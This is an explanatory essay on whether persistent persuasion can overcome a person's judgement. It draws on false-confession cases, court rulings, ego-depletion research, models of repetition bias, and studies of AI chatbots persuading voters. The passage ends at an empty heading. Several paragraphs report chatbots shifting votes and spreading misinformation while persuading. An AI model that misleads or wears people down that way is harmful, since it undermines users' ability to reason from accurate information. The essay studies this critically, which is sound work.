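# Whether persistent persuasion in conversation can overcome a person's judgement

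## What it means for persuasion to overcome judgement

Persistent persuasion is the attempt to change what a person does or believes by continuing after that person has resisted. Psychologists have studied it in police interrogation, requests for help or money, political messaging and, more recently, conversations between people and AI chatbots. Judges have dealt with it for much longer, since they must decide whether a jury may hear a confession that police obtained by long questioning. The persuader is the person or AI system attempting the change, and the target is the person being persuaded. Afterwards, it is often unclear whether the target changed their mind or only gave in, and whether persistence caused the result or accompanied something stronger, such as custody, a threat or a night without sleep.

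### A confession and a change of vote

In July 1997 someone raped and murdered Michelle Moore-Bosko in her flat in Norfolk, Virginia. A friend pointed the police to her neighbour Danial Williams, a 25-year-old Navy sailor, who drove himself to the station expecting to answer a few questions. *The Confessions* (Bikel, 2010), a documentary for American public television, reconstructed what followed. The police told Williams that he had failed a polygraph test, though he had passed it. One detective questioned him for more than eight hours, but he did not confess, and a colleague with a reputation for getting confessions took over. After 11 hours Williams confessed to hitting the victim with a shoe. The autopsy showed that the killer had stabbed and strangled her, so a detective went back to Williams. He changed his story to fit, knowing all along that it was untrue.

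His flatmate, Joseph Dick, confessed six months later. Dick told Bikel that he had wanted to say anything that would make the detective stop, and that he was sure DNA tests would clear him. The tests excluded him, but the charges remained. After months in jail, he began to believe that he had taken part. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of overturned American convictions, he apologised in court to the victim's family. It is hard to know how firmly he believed it then, because he also had a plea bargain to protect. The DNA came from another man, who later said repeatedly that he had acted alone. In 2016 a federal judge found both Williams and Dick innocent.

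Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which short chats with AI moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 US election, for example, a supporter of Kamala Harris might talk with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports on voters who started such conversations themselves before the US midterms.

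Most people would say that the detectives overcame Williams's judgement and that the chatbot left the voter's judgement intact. Explaining why requires several distinctions.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their reasoning in some other way. Coercion makes someone act by threatening them or removing their acceptable alternatives. A coerced person may still be reasoning well. For example, a suspect who confesses because he thinks nothing else will save him from execution has picked the better of two terrible options.

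One conversation can contain both coercion and manipulation. In *Interrogation and Confessions*, the law professor Richard Leo, who co-wrote a book on the Norfolk case, lists what the investigators did to Williams. They threatened him with a capital charge and promised a lesser one if he confessed, which is coercion. They also claimed to have DNA, hairs and witnesses against him when they had none, which is manipulation.

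According to Science News, the chatbots that gave voters the most information also gave them the most misinformation. Nature Asia quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warning that this can happen even when the chatbots are instructed to be truthful. Outside the laboratory, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A voter who reasons carefully from a false statistic can still reach a bad conclusion. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires an intention to deceive.

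### Giving in and coming to believe

Compliance means doing or saying what the persuader wants, whether or not one believes it is right or true. Internalisation means coming to believe what one was under pressure to accept. The distinction owes much to the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who set out its history in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

In his doctoral research, published in 1953, Kelman gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, then asked them to write essays on their views. He strongly encouraged one group to side with the message, including with an attractive and certain reward, and gave another group much more freedom. The group under pressure wrote more essays agreeing with the message. But on questionnaires given before and after, opinions moved further toward the message in the freer group, even among pupils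 whose essays had disagreed with it.

Kelman then looked at religious conversion and "thought reform", the intensive indoctrination sometimes called brainwashing, and found that neither fitted a division into public conformity and private acceptance. Converts did change their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depended on outside support. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, therefore separated three processes. In compliance, people accept influence to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are. In internalisation, they accept it because the content fits their own values.

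The 1958 experiment used Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful (with control over rewards and resources), attractive, credible, or none of these. Each student filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with the speaker neither watching nor in mind. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed attitude only under surveillance. The attractive speaker's effect depended on students having the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's effect held in all three conditions. The practical lesson for persuasion research is to measure agreement again after the persuader has left.

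Researchers on confessions use "internalised" more loosely than Kelman did, for any case in which the target comes to believe the accusation. This looser sense is more useful for comparing interrogations with chatbots, and it includes some changes that Kelman would have called identification. Dick's belief may be one of them, since it grew while his lawyer, and his parents on the lawyer's advice, were urging him to cooperate.

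*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) divides false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalised ones, a scheme that goes back to 1985. People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from the police, so we can learn little from them about persistence in an interrogation. About 200 people, for example, claimed to have kidnapped Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932, and a common motive today is to protect the real offender. In a compliant false confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to escape the situation or gain some benefit, which may be as small as permission to sleep or make a phone call.

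In an internalised false confession, an innocent person comes to believe they are guilty. In 1973 the 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dying. After hours of questioning, the police told him that he had failed a polygraph, which they said was infallible. He began to doubt himself, then concluded that it "really looks like I did it", and only later produced a vivid memory of killing her. Some scholars prefer to call such confessions "persuaded", because the belief often fades soon afterwards. But two of the six people wrongly convicted of a murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, still had vivid "memories" of the crime 20 years later, when DNA cleared them.

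Williams's confession was compliant throughout. Dick's was compliant at first and later became internalised, so a confession can change category even when the signed statement stays the same.

### Four forms of persistence

A persistent persuader may simply talk for longer, repeat the same claim or request, or bring new arguments. The Norfolk detectives told Williams over and over that he was lying, and kept demanding that he confess. The new arguments used on Williams and Dick were mostly inventions, such as the claim that they had failed polygraphs.

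These forms put different kinds of strain on a target. A longer conversation takes more time and energy, whatever its content. A claim repeated by the same speaker adds little or no evidence, so a target who finds it more believable at the tenth hearing is probably responding to something other than evidence. Repeating a request makes refusing harder, especially when the target suspects that the requests will never end. But a reasonable person ought to respond to good new arguments, so someone who changes their mind at the tenth argument because it was sound has exercised judgement, however stubborn the persuader was.

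In the voter experiments, the chatbots persuaded people largely by supplying more facts over several turns. A turn is one message from the target and the persuader's reply. This is persistence through new arguments, and it is only loosely relevant to what happened in Norfolk.

Real cases also mix persistence with other pressures. The Los Angeles Times' *Fontana police got him to admit to a murder that never happened* (2024) reports that Thomas Perez Jr. confessed, in an interrogation of more than 17 hours, to killing his father, who was alive and unharmed. The federal judge in his later lawsuit, whom the Latin Times quotes, also pointed to lack of sleep, mental illness and withdrawal from psychiatric medication. Such a case can't show what 17 hours of questioning would do to a rested and healthy person who was free to go.

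### The legal test of an overborne will

American courts have had to draw a line within this mixture. The due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment bars states from convicting someone on an involuntary confession, but it is hard to decide what makes a confession involuntary.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ashcraft v. Tennessee* (1944) concerned a Memphis man whom police suspected of arranging his wife's murder. They kept him in a room in the county jail from seven on a Saturday evening until about half past nine on Monday morning. The officers questioned him in relays because they became too tired to continue. One officer said that Ashcraft had a single five-minute break. The two sides disagreed about much of the rest, including whether he had ever confessed. A majority of the justices thought they did not need to settle these disputes, because thirty-six hours of such treatment was "inherently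 coercive" and any confession it produced was compelled.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He agreed that 36 hours of custody and questioning is coercive, but said that one hour is too. If the rule was now to be "dependent on the clock", he asked whether the limit was 24 hours, 12 or six. Because some people withstand for days pressure that would break others in hours, he thought the proper question was whether this man still had command of his own will when he spoke.

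The leading opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culombe v. Connecticut* (1961) came closer to Jackson's question, though it went in the suspect's favour. Arthur Culombe was 33, illiterate and intellectually disabled. The police held him from 23 February 1957 and questioned him on and off until the following Wednesday night, without giving him the lawyer he asked for. He confessed that night, after his wife had urged him to tell the truth. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for himself and one colleague, said that no single fact decides such cases. Courts should weigh the length and conditions of detention, the attitude of the police, the suspect's physical and mental state, and whatever else weakened or supported his resistance. A confession is admissible if it came from an "essentially free and unconstrained choice", but not if the suspect's will was "overborne" and his capacity for self-determination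 "critically impaired".

Frankfurter also observed that long questioning in a police station, even at intervals and well short of exhaustion, suggests to the prisoner that the questioner has a right to an answer. He acknowledged the test's weakness, calling voluntariness an "amphibian" because the word is supposed to describe a state of mind but is also a legal judgement on it. Judges can only infer the state of mind from the circumstances.

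Trial judges still weigh the circumstances as a whole, but they do not ask whether the confession is true. Leo traces how the Supreme Court removed reliability from the test, most explicitly in 1986. Kassin and colleagues observe that courts seldom find a confession involuntary when the police used psychological techniques, even deceptive ones. The case law is therefore a good source of factors to consider, but it does not establish how much questioning is too much, and a ruling that a confession was voluntary is weak evidence that the suspect's judgement was not overcome.

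### Three tests of overcome judgement

A definition that applies to both chatbot conversations and police questioning has to be more specific than "overborne". Three tests provide most of that definition.

One test is whether the target still endorses the change later, away from the persuader. Williams did not, since he never believed his confession and tried to withdraw his guilty plea. This test is the easiest to run because it needs only a follow-up interview, but it is clearly flawed, since the two people in Beatrice who still remembered a crime they had not committed would have passed it.

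A test of reasons therefore checks whether the change tracked the quality of what the persuader offered. If a weak or false argument would have moved the target just as far as a strong one, the argument was not what changed the target's mind. Researchers can check this by giving different groups better and worse arguments for the same conclusion. The test is harder to apply to Reilly. He drew a fairly sensible inference from a polygraph result he could not check, so his reasoning may have been sound even though his evidence was worthless. The voters who heard a mixture of true and false facts were in a milder version of the same position.

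The remaining test is exit, meaning whether the target can in practice end the conversation without unacceptable consequences. A participant in a chatbot study can do so by closing the window. Formal freedom to leave can be misleading, however. Leo points out that police can avoid the legal duties that come with custody by telling a suspect that he is free to leave. Derek Tice, another of the four sailors convicted in the Norfolk case, told a detective that he had decided to say no more, and according to the National Registry of Exonerations, the questioning resumed 13 minutes later.

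Williams's confession fails on all three counts, while a voter who checks the chatbot's figures a week later, finds them right and keeps the new opinion passes on all three and has been open to argument. The difficult cases fall between these two. The most important one for AI is that of someone who could have left at any point but stayed, and came to sincerely believe something on poor grounds. A chatbot can't physically confine anyone, so if persistence alone can overcome judgement, it would happen in this way.

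### How studies measure change

In experiments on attitudes, people usually rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100. The percentage-point shift (pp) is the difference between the average answer of people who talked to the persuader and that of a comparison group who did not. If the groups average 60 and 50, the shift is 10 pp, about the size that Simon reports for one large study of chatbots. That shift could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest did not move.

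To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 10-point shift equals 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift would count as a larger effect among people whose opinions were closer together.

Studies of requests and confessions mostly measure the share of people who comply. If 20% agree when asked once and 30% agree when asked repeatedly, compliance has risen by ten percentage points, or by half. This is different from a ten-point shift in attitude, because everyone who signed, paid or said yes may have done so without being convinced.

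## Theories of why persistence should work or fail

The officers who questioned Ashcraft worked in relays because they got tired, but nobody could relieve him. His situation illustrates one theory of why persistence works, which is that resisting takes effort and the target eventually can't keep it up. According to two other theories, people mistake repetition for evidence, or give in for immediate relief despite the later consequences. Persistence might also fail, because pressure makes people stubborn and they may be harder to fool than is commonly thought. Some of these theories explain only why people give in, while others explain why they come to believe, and they predict different outcomes if the persuader never stops.

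### Resistance that runs out

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed in *Ego Depletion* (1998) that every act of will draws on one limited resource, something like energy. Someone who has just resisted a temptation should therefore give up sooner on a frustrating puzzle, even though the tasks are unrelated. Refusing a persuader presumably draws on this resource too.

Knowles and Linn (2004), in *Resistance and Persuasion*, therefore predicted that a request should succeed more often late in a series than early. To test this, they showed 87 students seven television advertisements for political candidates and asked them to rate each one. Some students saw a particular advertisement first and others saw it last. Two more groups also saw it last, after a 12-minute film about holidays in Fiji. One group watched the film for things to enjoy, which was meant to let their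 resistance recover, and the other for things to criticise.

Averaged over all the students, the candidate did about equally well whether the candidate's advertisement came first or last. Knowles and Linn then divided the students by how sceptical they were of political advertising. Among the less sceptical, the candidate's average score was 9.2 when the advertisement came first and 16.0 when it came last, but only 3.1 when it came last and they had enjoyed the film before it. Among the sceptical, the average was 14.0 when it came first and 2.2 when it came last, and the score for last place stayed low after either version of the film. In the University of Arkansas' *How Can You Resist?*, Knowles compares resisting to exercise, saying that people who were not used to it got tired, while the others "were just warming up".

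I would not put much weight on these numbers. The split left about eleven people in each group, and the researchers reported it after their first analysis had disappointed them. It is also odd that the sceptics liked the first advertisement more than the other students did. Each advertisement was for a different candidate, too, so nobody faced a single persuader who kept going. Still, the study raises the possibility, important for all research on persistence, that an average of no change can hide people moving in opposite directions.

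A tired person might give in without believing what they are told, so tiredness alone doesn't explain how persistence could change beliefs. A theory from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which Knowles and Linn describe, could help explain it. Gilbert held that people can understand a statement only by briefly accepting it, even if the statement is "My dog is a Buddhist", and that doubt comes afterwards and takes effort. If he is right, a distracted or exhausted listener may never get as far as doubting.

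Deborah Davis and Richard Leo applied the resource theory to police questioning in 2012. They argued that a suspect who holds out for hours uses up his self-control and becomes less able to resist the pressure to confess. Stephanie Madon and colleagues later proposed that the suspect's resistance first rises, as in a fight-or-flight response, and then falls.

A 2016 study cast doubt on ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for a while. A team led by Martin Hagger ran the same depletion experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people, and the University of Cologne describes the overall effect as very close to zero. Roy Baumeister, who developed the theory, objected that the team had used a cut-down computer task that tired hardly anyone.

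*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect again in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, using tasks that specialists in the field had helped to choose. In one version, people crossed out the letter "e" in a printed text, under easier or harder instructions, and then worked on puzzles that had no solution. The depletion effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Under rules published in advance, they had excluded 30% of the participants for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still only 0.08 standard deviations.

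The result changed when the first task became much longer. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which means looking away from a cue that suddenly appears. The participants then had to respond to some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 standard deviations, which means the average tired person does worse than roughly 63% of rested people.

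Baumeister says in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that the new result from Dang and colleagues should settle the debate over ego depletion in his favour. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who has long argued for a different explanation, accepts the result but argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. He says it does not vindicate the more than 1,000 earlier studies, most of which tried to deplete people in a few minutes.

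The important question for persuasion is whether tired people are unable to resist or just do not feel like it. Inzlicht favours the second answer. Baumeister no longer describes depleted people as having run out of energy. He now says that they conserve their remaining energy and can still perform well if given a good enough reason. On either view, a tired person with a lot at stake can often keep refusing, so it no longer follows that everyone must eventually give in.

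*Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025) reports two experiments that tested Davis and Leo's account. Interviewers asked 154 students about minor misdeeds and another 486 about more serious ones, such as vandalism and assault. In the interrogation group, each denial led to 32 tedious follow-up questions, but students expected to have to meet a police officer if they admitted to a lot. A second group got the same tedious questions whatever they answered, and a control group got none. Many of the students then worked on unsolvable anagrams for as long as they liked. Across the two experiments, the interrogation group gave up after an average of 8.5 minutes, compared with 10.0 for the group with only the tedious questions and 10.9 for the control group.

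Only the difference between the interrogation and control groups was statistically reliable in the full sample. Longer questioning alone, the part of the design closest to pure persistence, had no clear effect. In the second experiment, some students did the anagrams before the interview to tire them out, but they did not admit to significantly more. The researchers suspect that the anagrams were too trivial to deplete anyone, and suggest trying something stronger, such as sleep deprivation. That is reasonable, but it leaves little direct support for the theory that depletion makes people confess, because giving up on a dull puzzle after an irritating interview is very different from confessing.

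### Repetition mistaken for evidence

Repetition might change even a well-rested person's mind if they lose track of where their evidence came from. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines "persuasion bias" as the failure to account for repetition in the information one receives. In the paper's model, a person's influence on a group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, because others hear the same opinion repeatedly through different people.

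Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a claim is true, and then you hear a piece of evidence that would be twice as likely to turn up if the claim were true as if it were false. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 2. Your odds were 1 to 4, and the evidence doubles them to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. If someone repeats the same evidence four more times, you have learned nothing new and should stay at 33%. But if you treat every hearing as fresh evidence, you double the odds every time:

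| Times you hear it | Correct belief | Belief if you count every hearing as new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 89% |

Someone who counts each repetition of the same weak evidence as new evidence could be more than 99% sure of the conclusion after ten hearings. A persuader who kept repeating it could bring them still closer to certainty. They would internalise the conclusion, meaning that they sincerely believed it, without any threat, fatigue or confinement.

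The weak point is the assumption that people do not notice the repetition. This is understandable in a social network, where you may not know that two friends read the same article, or that one of them is repeating what you said last week. Mayskaya (2017) describes an experiment with Li Song in which people seemed to make this mistake even in a circle of four, although the researchers attribute part of it to rational considerations. The University of Surrey's *Are we all being misled?* describes another experiment, in which more than 200 people updated their beliefs on numerical information. They treated repeated items as new, but they did not know that the researchers had repeated anything.

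Williams, by contrast, knew that the same detectives were repeating the same accusation. Persuasion bias better explains cases where someone presents one piece of evidence so that it looks like several. A chatbot that rewords one statistic five ways could do this, even if nobody designed it to.

Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, work out how much a persuader can gain by sending information in stages. In their model, the persuader chooses which tests to run but cannot lie about the results, like a prosecutor who decides what to investigate. If the listener updates exactly as probability theory requires, the persuader gains nothing from using stages, because one well-chosen test would work as well as any series.

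Most people are cautious and move only part of the way towards the correct belief when they get new evidence. Suppose a judge starts out 50% sure that a defendant is guilty and moves half the distance each time, and a test gives the right answer 75% of the time. After one result pointing to guilt, the judge should be 75% sure but reaches only 62.5%. After a second independent result pointing to guilt, the judge should be 90% sure but reaches only 73%. Persistence helps here because no single message can move a cautious person very far. It also helps after a bad result, because even a test that proved the defendant innocent would leave this judge with some suspicion, and the prosecutor could order another test.

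But Azrieli and Das find that the persuader's power over a cautious person stays limited, however long the series. They contrast this with a 2022 paper by Levy and colleagues, in which the target does not notice that the messages overlap. A persuader who sends that target enough messages can produce any belief. Unlimited persistence therefore gives unlimited power only over someone who makes this mistake. In the example of the cautious judge, moreover, the second test is real evidence, so more persuasion would have improved the judge's judgement by bringing the judge closer to the belief that the evidence supports.

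### Relief now, costs later

A suspect can confess with a clear head because he wants to go home, and neither of these theories is needed to explain that. In *The Decision to Confess Falsely Twenty-Five Years Later*, Leo restates the model of false confession that he and the sociologist Richard Ofshe published in 1997, which they based partly on game theory and partly on transcripts of recorded interrogations.

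In the model, interrogators first destroy the suspect's confidence in denial by making him think that he is caught, that nobody will believe him and that further resistance is futile. False evidence helps them do this. They then make confession look like his best remaining option. The inducements range from appeals to conscience and self-respect up to promises and threats about what will happen to him.

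A denial brings more questioning immediately, while a confession ends the questioning and leads to a trial that may be months away. People tend to give too much weight to what happens soon, which can make confessing more attractive. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline* cites earlier experiments in which people changed what they admitted to in order to avoid an immediate nuisance, even though this raised their risk of a later one. The tendency was stronger when the later nuisance was distant or uncertain, and when the questioning went on for longer. An innocent suspect may also, like Dick, expect never to face the later consequences.

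On this account, persistence works mainly through what the target expects. Confessing can spare a suspect only the questioning still to come, so the hours already past give him no reason to confess. If he knows that the police must release him at six o'clock, he can hold out until then, but if he thinks they will never stop, he has a reason to give in at once. If this is right, a persuader known for never giving up might hardly need to persist.

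The ability to leave also matters, because someone who can close the window does not need to agree with a chatbot to make it stop. The decision model therefore gives little reason to expect tireless chatbots to get agreement from people who are free to leave, unless leaving means losing something, such as a service they need or a companion they are attached to. The model explains only compliance, not changes in belief.

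### Why persistence might backfire

Nagging can make people less willing to do something, a reaction the psychologist Jack Brehm named reactance in 1966. When people feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose, they become motivated to get it back, and often want the forbidden option more than before. Knowles and Linn explain that reactance is stronger when the freedom is important and when the request is blatant, arbitrary or demanding. Repeating a demand could therefore increase a person's resistance.

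Knowles and Linn report newer work by Kathleen Fuegen and Brehm in which weak threats to freedom did not seem to provoke reactance and very strong ones seemed to overcome it. This would fit a suspect who argues back at first and then gives in. It also means a gentle persuader may be able to go on for a long time without triggering much reactance.

Knowles and Linn found that acknowledging people's resistance can reduce it. They asked 234 students how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 9, with a dean's statement that paying a little more tuition would get them a much better education. The average was 2.1, but it was 3.3 when the dean began by admitting that the students would not want to agree. In a second study with 369 students, the average rose from 2.5 to 3.3. The students still disagreed on average, but less strongly, even though the dean had given them no new argument. A persuader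 who stays polite, acknowledges the target's doubts and offers choices might avoid much of the resistance that a shouting detective would create.

Persistence also gives people more time to think. Knowles and Linn count scrutiny as a form of resistance, in which people who notice that someone is trying to persuade them examine each point more closely. This helps strong arguments and hurts weak ones. If scrutiny is the main effect of persistence, more messages will help a persuader who has a good case and hurt one who does not.

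The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that if listeners had usually ended up worse off for believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening. He concludes that people must be fairly good at checking claims against what they already believe, weighing arguments and working out whom to trust. Mercier points out that most propaganda, advertising and political campaigning changes few minds. He also thinks that people who are too tired or distracted to evaluate a message fall back on their existing views, whereas Gilbert's theory implies that they will believe whatever they have just heard.

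If Mercier is right, repeating a claim without adding reasons should have little effect, and might make people wonder what the persuader wants. Compliant false confessions are consistent with his view, since the people who make them know they are false. Internalised ones are harder to explain, though Mercier could reply that Reilly's mistake was to trust the police about the polygraph.

I find the argument more convincing about people in general than about any particular conversation. People can judge well on average and still make serious errors when they lack the usual clues about whom to trust, which are a speaker's past record, motives and reputation. A stranger or a chatbot may provide few of these clues.

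### Must a tireless persuader win?

A simple argument that persistence must eventually work is that everyone has some chance of giving in each time they are asked, so anyone who is asked often enough will give in. The calculations below use invented numbers to show what this argument assumes.

Suppose each request has a 10% chance of success, whatever happened before. The chance that someone refuses ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 65% of people will have agreed by the tenth request. By the 44th, about 99% will have.

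Suppose instead that half the people have a 20% chance of agreeing to each request and the other half will never agree. The first request still succeeds 10% of the time. But after ten requests only 45% of people have agreed, and that share can never exceed 50%, however many requests are made.

The chance might also change as a result of being asked. If people get worn down, it could rise by two percentage points after every refusal. If they get annoyed, it could halve. The share of people who have agreed would then look like this:

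| Assumption | 1 request | 3 requests | 10 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a 10% chance | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| Half never agree, half have a 20% chance | 10% | 24% | 45% | 49% |
| Chance rises by two points after each refusal | 10% | 32% | 88% | over 99% |
| Chance halves after each refusal | 10% | 17% | 19% | 19% |

All four rows start at the same value and are still fairly close after three requests, so we can learn very little about a persuader who never stops from a study that asks people two or three times. Whether such a persuader succeeds depends on how the chance of agreement changes over much later requests. If it fell to half its starting value on the second request, a third on the third and so on, everyone would still agree eventually, but persuading half of them would take more than 500 requests, which a machine could make but no human fundraiser would.

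The calculation also assumes that the target stays in the conversation. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of success, and after each refusal there is a 20% chance that the person leaves for good. Then only 36% of people will ever agree, even if the persuader is willing to go on forever. If the chance of leaving is 50%, only 18% will. An easy exit therefore limits how many people eventually agree, just as it would if some people could never be persuaded.

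To find out which pattern is closest to the truth, researchers would need to record how often each request succeeds among the people who have refused all the earlier ones. A level rate would support the simple argument, and a rising rate would suggest that people wear down. A falling rate would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that everyone is getting more annoyed or that the people who were willing to agree have left the group. In the second row of the table, the second effect alone lowers the rate from 10% on the first request to about 2% on the tenth, although no individual has changed.

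An experiment could separate these explanations by taking people who have refused five times and giving a random half of them a day off before the next request. If resistance runs out, the rested people should refuse more often than the others. If annoyance was making people refuse, the rested people should agree more often, assuming the annoyance fades overnight. If the people still refusing are just the stubborn ones, the break should make no difference.

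The other theories need different experiments. If people give in to make the requests stop, telling them exactly when the requests will end should make them much less likely to do so. This should matter less if they give in because they are exhausted. If people have been counting each message as new evidence, telling them that five messages all come from one source should lower their belief. It should not change the beliefs of people who agreed only to get away, and a private questionnaire would help to identify them. Some chatbot experiments already record what people believe after every turn, but they would also have to record who stops replying.

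## Case records of police interrogation and indoctrination

No ethics committee would let researchers question an unwilling person for 16 hours to see whether they gave in. Police officers and the captors of soldiers in wartime have done this, and religious recruiters have spent days trying to persuade people by gentler means. Records of these cases describe more persistent persuasion than any laboratory could attempt, but most of the police records cover only people who gave in.

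### How an accusatory interrogation proceeds

The best-known American method is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s with Fred Inbau. Kassin and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, an investigator interviews the suspect to decide whether they are lying, asking 15 to 20 questions that are supposed to provoke telling reactions and watching for signs such as slouching or looking away. These signs are poor evidence of lying. Ordinary people detect lies with about 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, and training and experience do not reliably improve on that. Some innocent people therefore reach the second stage, an interrogation by someone who is already sure of their guilt and treats each denial as an obstacle.

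The second stage has nine steps. The suspect sits alone with the interrogator in a small, bare, soundproofed room, away from family and friends. The interrogator first states flatly that the suspect did it, then interrupts denials and disputes alibis. Reid training teaches that the more often people deny something, the harder it becomes to get a confession. The interrogator also presents evidence and, in the United States, may invent it, because the Supreme Court allowed such lies in 1969.

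The interrogator may also show sympathy by offering the suspect a moral excuse. He might tell a suspected thief that nobody could support a family on what the company pays. Eventually the interrogator asks a question with two answers, both of them admissions, such as whether the suspect killed in cold blood or by accident. Once the suspect has chosen one, the interrogator works to turn it into a full account of the crime.

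American courts usually exclude confessions that police obtained by openly promising leniency. But a suspect whom police tell that a death was probably an accident may reasonably infer that an accident carries a lighter sentence. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers falsely confessed. Each played down his own part and expected to go home afterwards.

In *The Fallacy of Defense Attorney Claims* (2025), John E. Reid and Associates, the firm that teaches the Reid Technique, attributes false confessions, with very few exceptions, to coercive or inappropriate behaviour by the investigator rather than to the technique itself. In *Misinformation About the Reid Technique* (2026), the firm also objects that academics who link the technique to false confessions have misrepresented it. Whether or not the firm is right, the technique adds isolation, deception and hints of leniency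 to the repeated demands.

### Michael Crowe

On 21 January 1998, a family in Escondido, California, found 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe stabbed to death in her bedroom. The police separated her 14-year-old brother Michael from his parents and questioned him that day and the next two. They recorded the sessions on video, and a federal appeals court described much of what happened when it ruled on the family's civil case, *Crowe v. County of San Diego*, in 2010.

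Crowe first told the police that he had woken at about half past four with a headache, gone to the kitchen and noticed nothing wrong. The detectives thought he should have seen his sister's body. They later tested him with a voice stress analyser, a device supposed to detect lies. Kassin and colleagues point out that nobody has validated it for that purpose. The detectives told him that he had failed the test and falsely claimed that they had found blood in his room.

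When Crowe kept saying that he remembered nothing, the detectives suggested that there were two Michaels, a good one and a bad one, and that the good one might not know what the bad one had done. They also told him that he could expect help if he confessed and prison if he did not. At one point he warned them that the story he was about to tell was a lie, then said he had killed his sister out of jealousy. But he also told them, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it."

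Prosecutors were preparing to try Crowe and two of his friends when DNA tests found Stephanie's blood on the sweatshirt of Richard Tuite, a mentally ill drifter who had been knocking on doors nearby that night. The prosecutors dropped the charges against the boys. A jury convicted Tuite of manslaughter, but a court overturned the verdict and a second jury acquitted him in 2013. A judge declared Crowe factually innocent in 2012.

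Crowe's confession was partly compliant and partly internalised. He made up a story to satisfy the detectives, but he also seems to have concluded that he must be guilty, since people he trusted said they had proof. Repetition alone would hardly have given him that reason. The three days gave the detectives time to answer each of his objections, including that he had no memory of the crime. The recordings cannot show whether the same lies would have convinced him in an hour.

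### How long known false confessions took

A single case may be unusual, so researchers have gathered many. *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) covers 125 false confessions that American police obtained between 1971 and 2002. Drizin and Leo searched news and legal databases for disputed confessions, then looked for court papers, police reports and recordings, and for lawyers who could tell them more. For some cases they found only newspaper stories.

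They counted a confession as false only if the evidence fell into one of four categories:

- In eight cases there had been no crime. Three people in Alabama, for example, went to prison for killing a newborn baby, although the supposed mother had been sterilised and could not have given birth.
- In 11 cases the suspect could not physically have committed the crime. Some had been in jail at the time.
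- In 57 cases scientific evidence cleared the suspect, usually DNA.
- In 92 cases someone identified the real offender.

The numbers add up to more than 125 because some cases had more than one kind of proof. About four-fifths of the suspects had confessed to murder.

Drizin and Leo could find out how long the interrogation had lasted for only 44 people:

| Interrogation lasted more than | People | Share of the 44 |
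|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 37 | 84% |
| Twelve hours | 22 | 50% |
| One day | 5 | 11% |
| Two days | 2 | 5% |
| Three days | 1 | 2% |

These interrogations lasted 16.3 hours on average, with a median of 12. Most interrogations are much shorter. Kassin and colleagues cite a survey of 631 North American investigators, who estimated that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours and that their longest had lasted 4.2 hours on average. Suspects in another survey reported an average of about an hour and a half.

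Researchers often cite this contrast as evidence that long questioning wears innocent people down. But seven people confessed falsely in less than six hours, so an exceptionally long interrogation is not necessary to produce a false confession.

### The dispute over these figures

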